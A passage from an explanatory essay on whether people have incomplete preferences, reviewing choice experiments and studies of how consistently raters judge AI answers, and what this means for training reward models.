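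Pairs can also go unranked because of a veto. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) illustrates a method that treats one option as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, with a veto if it is two or more points worse on any criterion. If one option scores 0, 0 and 2 and another scores 1, 1 and 0, neither counts as at least as good as the other. The second does better on two criteria, but the veto rules it out because it is two points worse on the third, and the first does better on only one.

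Cailloux and Destercke also describe methods that use a range of possible utility functions to represent what an analyst doesn't know. An analyst who had learned only that the student's weight lies between 0.3 and 0.5 would write down the same set U, even if the student had a precise weight of 0.36 and a complete ranking. The same set can represent a gap in her preferences or a gap in the analyst's knowledge of them, so a good fit to this model doesn't by itself show that her preferences are incomplete.

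In *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006), Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed how choices could distinguish a tie from a missing preference. If two options are tied, replacing one with the other in any set of options should leave the rest of a person's choices unchanged. Suppose the student would accept either law or music, and either music or the better-paid legal job, but only the better-paid job when choosing between the two legal jobs. She can't be indifferent between law and music, because when the alternative is the better-paid legal job, she would accept music but not the ordinary legal job. To apply this method, though, a researcher has to know every option the student would accept from each set, and a forced choice yields only one.

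### Contradictions without mistakes

Suppose the student must choose one career from each pair. She takes the lower-paid legal job over music, music over the better-paid legal job, and the better-paid legal job over the lower-paid one. These choices form a circle, but she has made no mistake, because she never turned down an option she preferred. If she picks at random whenever she has no preference, her choices will form this circle a quarter of the time.

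Repeating a question doesn't show whether a preference is missing, tied or mistaken. If someone asked twice to choose between law and music gives different answers half the time, a researcher using Birnbaum's method would solve 2e(1 − e) = 0.5, where e is her error rate, and conclude that she makes a mistake on 50% of her choices. A reward model trained on her answers would likewise treat them as noise around a tie.

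The student can also lose money. If she swaps the better-paid legal job for music, and then music for the ordinary legal job, she ends up $1,000 a year worse off, although neither swap was for something worse than what she had. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up, or by adopting a rule such as "when in doubt, take the money". The rule would make her choices consistent, and nobody could tell from them that she had ever been in doubt.

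Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". This prompted Costa-Gomes and colleagues to ask whether people become more consistent when they don't have to choose.

### Paying to put off a choice

Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Experimenters have measured this kind of hesitation by charging people for more time to choose. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since she would be content with either option now.

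*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) developed this reasoning, and *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) tested it. In the experiment, people compared a gamble with a sum of money. They could commit to one at once and receive a small bonus, or decide a week later without the bonus. A person who preferred the gamble should have committed to it, and an indifferent person should have committed to either. Danan and Ziegelmeyer took waiting as a sign that the person couldn't rank the two, and they concluded that "preferences are significantly incomplete".

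However, a person with a complete ranking today might also wait if she expected to know more in a week or thought her circumstances might change. She would be paying for flexibility, as people do when they buy a refundable ticket.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who could postpone a choice with people who couldn't. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, they showed participants all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets. One group had to choose a headset from each set, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, a computer picked one of the sets for each person, who then made a final choice from it, and a quarter of the participants received the headset they had chosen. These winners paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second if they had postponed. They paid £4 or £6 if they changed an earlier choice, so a person who was unsure had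 a reason to postpone instead of guessing.

Of the 154 people who could postpone, about 35% did so at least once, typically for around 12 of the 26 sets. Among all 154, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of the 128 who had to choose. But people who postpone make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers simulated people choosing at random from the same sets and subtracted the share who were consistent by chance. After the correction, the figures were 61% and 57%.

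All participants filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find it to make decisions, and their answers give better evidence that forced choice was the problem. The table shows the share of participants who never contradicted themselves.

| | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Being able to postpone a choice made a large difference to indecisive people but almost none to decisive ones. These figures aren't corrected for the number of choices, so they probably overstate the benefit.

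The researchers also tested a model in which a person chooses a headset only if it beats all the others offered, and otherwise postpones. This model fitted better than one with a complete ranking for 81% of those who postponed, and it fitted perfectly for 30% of them. One participant chose headset v from v, w and y, and chose z from z, w and y, but postponed when offered v and z together.

There are at least three other reasons why people might postpone. They might want information, since participants in the first experiment could try out the headsets before their final choice. In the second experiment they couldn't, and people postponed about as often. They might also want to avoid the effort of deciding. The researchers excluded 58 people from the first experiment for postponing even when only one headset was on offer, since there was no other headset to rank it against. The main results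 also held with these people included. Finally, people may not have formed some of their preferences yet, and may need practice to work out what they like. Among those who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new set, and leaving out everyone's first five decisions reduced the difference between the groups from 14 percentage points to eight.

The result may also be specific to goods like headsets. In a third experiment, which used gambles instead, there was no significant overall difference in consistency between people who had to choose and people who could postpone.

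### Letting chance decide

In a 2017 study, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question several times and offered them a way to avoid choosing that didn't involve waiting. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 70% of participants gave varying answers, and many were willing to pay a small amount to have a random device choose for them. Random error is a poor explanation for this willingness to pay, because someone who pays for a coin toss has decided to leave the choice to chance.

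In later work, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people lists of choices in which one gamble stayed the same and the other changed gradually from row to row. In each row, people could choose a gamble or set the chance of receiving each one in steps of 10 percentage points. This design resembles the small-improvement test. If the changing gamble gets better with every row, a person can be indifferent in at most one row. Between 50% and 75% of participants, depending on the question, chose to randomise over a range of rows.

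But some people with complete preferences like to randomise. Suppose a bag contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and someone can win $10 by betting on the colour of the next ball. If she bets on red, her chance of winning could be anything from 0% to 100%. If she tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on, her chance is exactly 50%, whatever is in the bag. A cautious person may definitely prefer the coin toss to either bet. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether people had failed to rank the gambles or had complete preferences that favour randomising.

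Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to tell a missing preference from a tie. Participants made a series of choices between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, and could let a random device choose for them. About half used the device more than once, which is too often for a tie. In a second experiment, using the device cost a small amount. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, about half of those who used it repeatedly were never willing to pay, and about a third always were. Those who were always willing seem to have liked randomising. Never being willing to pay is what one would expect of people who used the device only because they couldn't rank the bets.

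Cettolin and Riedl report that neither mistakes nor "intransitive indifference", in which a person treats two bets as equal because the difference between them is too small to notice, can explain the pattern. Their conclusion still depends on how a refusal to pay is interpreted, because someone who is only mildly cautious might like the coin toss but not enough to pay for it.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found a way to avoid this problem that doesn't involve payment. They showed people two shapes and offered a prize for betting on the larger one. For each bet, people stated what chance of winning the same prize would be as good as the bet, and they could give a range instead of a single figure. The computer then drew a chance of winning at random. People received that chance if it was above their range and the bet if it was below. If it fell inside the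 range, a coin toss decided which they got.

Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for the left shape and the same range for the right shape. A complete preference with a taste for hedging can't explain these ranges. Both include a 54% chance of the prize, so she has accepted a coin toss between the left bet and the 54% chance in place of the 54% chance itself, and she has done the same with the right bet. If she likes to hedge, she should also accept an even mixture of those two coin tosses. That mixture gives her the 54% chance half the time and one of the two bets, chosen at random, the other half. Exactly one of the bets will win, so choosing at random gives her a 50% chance, and the whole mixture gives her a 52% chance. She would be accepting a 52% chance of the prize in place of a 54% chance, which nobody who wants the prize would do.

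Halevy and colleagues found that many choices fit the standard theory, which gives each bet a single figure. The choices that didn't fit it often didn't fit even a very general class of complete preferences that allows for hedging. This is probably the best evidence that some people who randomise can't rank their options. But all the participants wanted to bet on the larger shape, and measuring the shapes would have ended their indecision. The experiment therefore shows that missing information can leave people unable to rank two bets, but it wasn't meant to show that conflicting values can do the same.

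### "I don't know" and "either will do"

Nielsen and Rigotti took the most direct approach by letting people say they had no preference. The 639 participants in their main experiment compared gambles whose payout depended on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later was a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. For each of 50 pairs, a participant could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know".

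The difficulty is giving people a reason to answer honestly. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would use their rankings to learn which gambles they liked, then choose between two other gambles for them. The algorithm ignored any pair marked "I don't know". Participants therefore had a reason to rank the pairs they could, and to answer "I don't know" when a guess might mislead the algorithm.

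Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, and those who did gave that answer for an average of only 3.3 of the 50 pairs. Participants seem to have understood how "I don't know" differed from a tie. When a gamble appeared beside an exact copy of itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants tended to report ties when the gambles had similar payouts and to answer "I don't know" when the payouts were further apart. They probably didn't choose "I don't know" out of laziness, because it took them slightly longer than ranking the gambles (10.5 seconds versus 8.8, p = 0.076).

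Not knowing the odds explains few of the "I don't know" answers. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% answered "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 other people the exact odds, the share was 37%. Most of the gaps in preference therefore seem to come from people's attitudes to risk. Missing information can produce the same answer, though. When the researchers hid some of the payouts from another 200 people and wrote others as needlessly complicated sums, 76% answered "I don't know" at least once.

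The same 639 participants also compared all the gambles when they had to pick one from each pair. Circular choices were then more common, at 4.0% compared with 1.7% when people could decline to rank a pair. The 1.7% counts only circles of clear preferences, and it rises to 3.3% if circles that include a tie also count. Unranked and tied pairs explain only a small part of the circles in the forced choices, because such pairs featured in 29% of the circles but also in 22% of the consistent sets of choices.

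Participants also contradicted clear preferences they had reported, choosing the other gamble in 14% of cases when they had to pick one of the two. These switches were most common on the pairs that other people most often left unranked (a correlation of about 0.8). Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the switches reveal gaps in their preferences that people aren't aware of. If so, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is too high to accept as it stands, because people with complete preferences also make more mistakes on difficult pairs, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish these mistakes from gaps.

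Halevy and colleagues add that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee honest answers, and that a participant who would most like to randomise has no way to teach the algorithm that preference.

*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes an experiment designed to measure ties. Gerasimou gave 138 people 50 sets of two to four options and let them choose as many as they liked from each set. Each option was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. At the end, he picked one set for each person. Anyone who had chosen only some of its options now had to settle on one, and lost £1.20 if they picked one they hadn't chosen before. Anyone who had chosen all of them received one at random, so a person with a favourite had a reason not to choose everything.

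Of the 138 participants, 98 chose everything in at least one set. In sets of two, people chose both options 16% of the time. Gerasimou looked for the complete ranking, with or without ties, that best matched each person's choices. For 100 participants, that ranking matched at least 35 of their 50 choices, and for 83 of those 100 it included at least one tie.

Ties therefore seem to be common, and an experiment that forces people to break them will record preferences they don't have. But a person who can't rank two pairs of gift cards may also be content to receive one at random, so some of these apparent ties may be missing preferences. Gerasimou's analysis assumes that each person has a complete ranking, so a missing preference can show up only as a tie or as a choice that doesn't fit that ranking. On average, nearly 11 of a person's 50 choices didn't fit. People with more such choices also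 tended to take longer and select more options, and Gerasimou suggests that some of them may have had no clear preferences. They may also have selected several options just to keep them available, since choosing between them later was free.

The share of people who seem to have an incomplete preference varies widely with how researchers test for it. Nielsen and Rigotti review several studies, including experiments by Cohen and colleagues in the 1980s and by Cubitt and colleagues in 2015.

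| How people could avoid ranking a pair | Share who did so |
|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" and let the experimenter choose (Cohen and colleagues) | about 10% |
| Pay to postpone the choice (Costa-Gomes and colleagues) | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" and have the answer ignored (Nielsen and Rigotti) | 39% |
| Randomise over a range of choices (Agranov and Ortoleva) | 50–75% |
| Say "unsure", then give a best estimate anyway (Cubitt and colleagues) | 87% |

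The studies used different goods and gambles and asked different numbers of questions, which must explain some of the spread in their results. What participants lost by declining to choose probably matters too. In the study by Cubitt and colleagues, participants lost nothing by saying they were unsure, because their best estimate still determined their reward. In the studies by Cohen and colleagues, participants who declined lost control of the outcome. When people lose a lot by declining, some who have no preference will choose anyway, and when they lose little, some who have a slight preference will decline to avoid committing to it.

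Raters may mark two AI answers as impossible to compare for different reasons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model that accepts "incomparable" as an answer, and notes that a rater may give it because the request was ambiguous or because the two options serve conflicting goals. A clearer request would help only in the first case.

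## How consistent are the people who rate AI answers?

Most people who rate AI answers have to pick one answer or give each a score, so the data don't show any gaps in their preferences. Asking a rater the same question twice could help reveal these gaps, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used datasets seldom include repeated questions. Researchers know much more about how often raters disagree with one another than about how consistent each rater is.

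### Disagreeing with others and contradicting oneself

In early work on RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its raters on dialogue data the company released in 2022. Two people picking at random would agree 50% of the time.

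Agreement rates between raters can't show whether a rater has a preference. Two people would agree about 63% of the time if they had identical preferences but each chose against them a quarter of the time. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes but, in each pair, three quarters of people preferred one answer and a quarter preferred the other. If a researcher repeated the questions, a person in the first group would match her earlier answers only about 63% of the time, while a person in the second would match them every time.

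High agreement doesn't show that raters have preferences either. Two raters who can't tell which medical answer in each pair is better may both always pick the longer one, and so agree on every pair.

Raters often disagree for sensible reasons. Wu reports that in *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, raters' preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples for systematic reasons rather than because of random error. For instance, one rater might want a short answer and another a thorough one.

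Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found the same among 1,500 people from 75 countries who talked with 21 AI models and scored their replies. Preferences differed even among people who asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. The model that Americans chose most often was their favourite only 45% of the time. Such differences may leave a developer unsure what to do, but they give no reason to doubt that each person has a preference.

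### Two scores for one reply

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether participants in the PRISM data contradicted themselves. Each participant typed a message, and up to four models replied. She scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which she didn't see. The conversation then continued with the model she had scored highest, which gave two replies at each turn for her to score.

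The researchers looked for pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical messages and identical replies. Nearly all of the others had different replies to the same message, and a person can reasonably like one reply more than another. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many of the 683 pairs had identical replies, so their figures don't give the rate at which people contradicted themselves.

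They also write that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs she rated. That figure probably has the same problem. A wider search in their appendix covers 43,933 pairs, of which 55% have scores at least 15 points apart. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations. Four opening replies make six pairs, so the opening turns alone could supply about 48,000 pairs of different replies to the same message. Most of the "inconsistencies" in the wider search may therefore be cases where a rater preferred one reply to another.

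The strongest evidence comes from 44 pairs in which the message, the reply and the model were identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into the four categories they had proposed.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about whether you can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
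| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that a person who leads an insurrection isn't good | 63 and 85 |

These percentages, including the 57%, are shares of the contradictions, not of all ratings, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their differing scores. Someone who gave the same greeting the same score twice would not appear in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

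The researchers also did the sorting themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, and classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. They treat this link between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but their sorting method made the link very likely. They note that a person with no opinion and a person with a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

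The rater who scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 may have been careless when she gave it 10, but 50 and 100 could both express the settled opinion that the reply was fine. She might have chosen the middle of the slider because the reply was nothing special, and the top because it could hardly have been better. The students in Ariely and colleagues' study had a similar problem when they put prices on keyboards and trackballs.

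In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have given both scores on the same occasion. One participant thanked the model for its advice, and the reply mentioned "useful tips on better investing your money". She scored this reply twice, at 100 and 50. To receive it on two occasions, she would have had to hold nearly the same conversation twice. It seems more likely that the model produced the same reply twice in one turn and that she scored the two copies side by side. In that case, she didn't change her mind over time. She may have thought she was supposed to give the two replies different scores, or scored one of them carelessly.

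The 44 cases show that a single score can be a very poor measure of what a rater thinks of a reply, but they are weaker evidence that she has no opinion of it.

### The same request in different words

In Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States instead scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, without seeing any AI answers. No rater scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. Up to 100 people had rated both prompts in each pair, which gave 673 pairs of scores. In 240 of these (35.7%), the scores were at least 15 points apart.

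Many of those gaps were also sensible. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of the seven pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, while the other asked which personal details it keeps about its pupils. Across these four pairs, people scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher about 106 times. So nearly half of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores differed in the direction the researchers expected from a consistent rater.

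The other three pairs are more informative, because the researchers judged that both prompts made the same request in different words. In 29% of cases the two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
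| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Manipulating the boron in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a prompt that asked how to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. She gave 0 to a prompt that asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that she responded to the wording and constructed her preference on the spot.

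The averages suggest that the two technical pairs need different explanations. People rated the first reactor prompt about 15 points higher on average, so its wording probably raised their ratings. Alarms may sound more frightening than an automatic shutdown, and "maximise power" could be read as an ordinary engineering goal. The app prompts had almost equal averages, so some people must have rated one prompt much higher while others did the opposite. That looks more like random error, or like people reading the prompts differently.

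The prompts may also differ in more than wording. In one of the app prompts, the researcher wants to find weaknesses "without exploiting them". Ghafouri and colleagues used a rule for the other pairs that a statement of safe intentions should make a prompt less harmful.

There is no measure of how much people's scores vary when the wording stays the same. If 15% of raters would move by more than 30 points on an exact repeat, the 17% found here would be almost no evidence that wording affects scores. If only 2% would, the change in wording would explain most of the 17%.

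### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that if a developer removed inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful would flip for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They also found that the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, and that inconsistency and harm scores correlated at −0.65. If inconsistency were just random error, it shouldn't make people more lenient.

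To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ average variance of equally large random sets of her scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But some prompts within a theme are much more harmful than others, and a rater who notices this will have a higher ratio than one who doesn't.

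People who score almost everything near 100 may look consistent only because their scores have little room to vary. The ratio partly corrects for this, since their random sets will also vary little. It doesn't help when someone reaches the top of the scale only in certain themes. For example, two people might rate three weapons prompts of increasing danger and three harmless prompts.

| | Weapons prompts | Harmless prompts | Average score | Ratio for weapons |
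|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient rater | 40, 70, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 35 | 0.49 |

The lenient rater's scores for the weapons prompts have a variance of 900. Random sets of three of her scores have an average variance of 1,830, so the ratio is 0.49. She looks less consistent than the strict rater and gives lower scores, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' data. Yet neither rater has contradicted herself, and the lenient rater has told the researcher more about the prompts.

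In their statistical model, the ratio also seems to depend more on the prompts than on the people. The theme accounted for about half of the variation that the model attributed to themes, raters and leftover error, while the rater accounted for about 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted a rater's ratio, and they conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent raters in advance. They may be right, but these traits would also be poor predictors if the ratio mostly reflected how varied the prompts in a theme are.

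The 18.6% comes from simulated panels of five raters, in which a prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of the raters (those with lower ratios), instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The published figure is close to the sum of the two sets of changes (28 of 150, or 18.7%), although the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated.

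Either way, the half with lower ratios was also stricter. Replacing a mixed panel with a strict one would flip some verdicts even if every rater had a firm opinion about every prompt. The simulation shows that verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but it doesn't show that the excluded raters had no preferences.

### Asking the same rater again

The most direct test of consistency is to show a rater the same two answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale, in an experiment where people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. A model had written one answer in each pair using personal information about the person and the other without it. People could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

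Three days later, ten participants judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of comparisons (51 of 75). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called the answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

If people's true preferences stayed fixed over the three days, Birnbaum's method gives an error rate of 20%. People would also show 68% agreement if they had a firm preference in 36% of the pairs and picked at random in the rest. Two answers per question aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

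The figure is also imprecise. With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s, and the range is even wider because only ten people took part. In some of the 24 mismatches, people may have moved to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice. Slight preferences changed more often than strong ones, as one would expect since near-ties are easier to tip, but in a sample this small the gap could be chance. Some people may also have had good reasons to change their minds, since they were judging answers to their own questions and might have needed something different three days later.

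Raters seem much more consistent in a second set of repeated ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate different kinds of similarity between two AI answers on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the answers in the opposite order, which gave 24 repeats for each kind of similarity.

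| Kind of similarity | Same rating on the repeat | Different raters within one point | Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 78% | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 82% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 84% | 0.61 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The raters agreed with each other least about similarity of meaning, but they also gave the same rating twice most often when judging it. No rating changed by more than one point when repeated. Much of the disagreement between raters therefore seems to reflect steady differences in how they judge similarity, which an agreement rate alone would not have shown.

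Still, these raters had an easier task. They weren't saying which answer they preferred, and after a dozen items some may have remembered what they said the first time.

Researchers have repeated questions more times in studies of moral choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The same comparisons appeared in ten sessions over two weeks, with changes only to the order of the patients and the order of their features. People changed their answers to the controversial comparisons roughly 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

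A later study with over 400 participants, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), found that participants changed their answers roughly 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. It repeated six comparisons in every session and showed each of them twice within a session. Like Birnbaum's repeated questions within a block, this design can help separate mistakes from changes of mind.

People seem to have been more consistent when deciding who should get a kidney than when judging chatbot answers, though the studies differ too much for a close comparison. This is probably because each patient was described by a short list of features, such as years on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add, so a person could settle on a rule and apply it every time. Two paragraphs of text differ in many ways, and a rater may notice different ones on different days.

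The experiments on AI answers can't show whether any rater's preferences are circular. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave people only two answers to each question, and a circle needs at least three. PRISM participants scored up to four replies, but scores always fall into an order. To look for circles, a researcher would have to show one rater all three pairs from a set of three answers, several times. If a rater with a settled ranking made a mistake 20% of the time on each pair, her choices would form a circle in 16% of passes through the three pairs, so only a higher rate would suggest a cause other than these mistakes.

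### Scoring and ranking the same conversations

Raters can also contradict themselves when the task changes, as in a preference reversal. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover studied two common ways of collecting feedback on AI answers, rating each answer on its own and comparing two answers. The two methods implied different preferences about 60% of the time. A figure like this depends heavily on ties, since a person can give two answers the same rating and still prefer one. People tended to give higher ratings to answers that packed in more information, but to favour accuracy when they compared two answers.

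A more recent experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found closer agreement. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned, and each talked with four models side by side on up to four topics. After each set of conversations, they ranked the models, scored each conversation from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

In 68.8% of cases, the rater gave her highest score to the model she ranked first, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers also compared the full orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and found an average of 0.57. Ignoring ties, the scores and the ranking therefore put two models in the same order nearly 80% of the time.

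This agreement probably reflected people's individual preferences, not just a shared view of which conversation was best. The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's profile and the same four conversations, and asked it to rank them as that person would. It identified the person's favourite only 40% of the time, so people's own scores contained a good deal of information about their rankings that an outside judge didn't have.

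Even so, the favourite changed in nearly a third of cases within a single sitting, though some of these changes may be due to ties or slips with the slider. People's behaviour matched their stated favourites even less often. The model a person spoke to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time. But this is weak evidence of a contradiction, because people may write more to a model when its answers leave something out.

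In PRISM-X, scores, rankings and subscription prices for the group as a whole all put the four models in the same order. Individual contradictions seem to have largely cancelled out, as random errors would, whereas the classic preference reversals mostly ran in one direction.

All three methods could still share a bias, for instance if people mistake length for quality. People in PRISM-X tended to prefer longer replies whichever method the researchers used. In the first turn, each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a person would choose a reply by 57%, and models that wrote more also got higher scores and rankings.

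### When raters defend a choice they didn't make

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Later experiments also found it for moral opinions, although people noticed between a third and a half of those swaps.

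Wu tried the same thing with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogue data and picked the better one in each pair. On some trials, they then saw their chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

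The participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none of their four. One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then replaced it with a confused answer describing Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu concludes that context shapes the preferences raters report in ways they can't detect. That may be right, but a rater could easily miss a swap even if her original choice reflected a real preference. She had just read two unfamiliar texts on the same subject, and the next page showed only one. To notice the swap, she had to remember which sentences belonged to which answer. Someone could prefer one of two insurance policies for good reasons and still not notice, a minute later, that she had been given the other.

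Participants' written reasons support this explanation in many cases. Wu used AI models to classify each reason as referring to the answer the participant had originally chosen or to the one on the screen, and then checked the classifications.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer she had chosen | 18 (9%) |
| Gave reasons that fit only the answer she had chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
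| Gave reasons that fit the answer on the screen | 42 (21%) |
| Wrote something too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

In the second row, people were still explaining their original choice while looking at the wrong answer. They apparently remembered why they had made that choice and paid little attention to the page. This suggests they had reasons when they chose, which is some evidence of a preference. The vague comments don't favour either explanation.

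The 42 cases in the third row are the best evidence for Wu's view, but they are only about a fifth of the swaps. Even in these cases, people asked what makes an answer better can usually find something to praise. A participant who praised an answer's clear list of steps may have described it accurately and still preferred the other answer overall.

Other people probably noticed the swap and didn't object. Nine participants who hadn't questioned any of their four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or that complaining might cost them their payment. Wu argues that silent doubts make no difference to developers, because rating platforms record only the choice. But in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, so the platform records what the rater originally picked. The 91% measures how often people would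 miss a recording error, not how many ratings are wrong.

The pairs may have made swaps easier to miss. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance, so the two answers in many pairs were probably about equally good. People might be much quicker to object if they had chosen a correct answer and then saw an obviously wrong one in its place.

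Showing people the original pair again would have been a better test of their preferences. Someone who had only forgotten which text was which should make the same choice, but someone who had no preference, or who had formed a new one while defending the wrong answer, might choose the other text. Wu didn't repeat the pairs, but cites earlier experiments that followed people's later choices. In one, people were led to think they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, and their preferences shifted towards it. In another, reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. Forgetting alone can't easily explain these results. At least some of these preferences were weak enough to change when people were shown a false record of them.

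This is also a reason to be cautious about one of the most reassuring results in PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Some of that agreement probably reflects lasting opinions. But people who will defend an answer they rejected a moment ago may also endorse an old statement because they know it's theirs. Asking participants to write a new description before showing them the old one would have been a harder test.

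## What does a reward model learn from inconsistent answers?

A developer training a reward model usually sees only the raters' choices, including some they might reverse a few days later. The scores in a fitted Bradley–Terry model mean different things depending on why those choices were inconsistent.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the best-fitting scores reproduce every answer's average win rate. This makes it possible to work out the scores by hand. If a rater compares three answers equally often, and picks A over B 70% of the time and A over C 80% of the time, the scores must give A an average win rate of 75%. The predicted rate for each pair can be wrong as long as the averages are right. The answer with the highest average therefore gets the highest score.

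### Errors and biases

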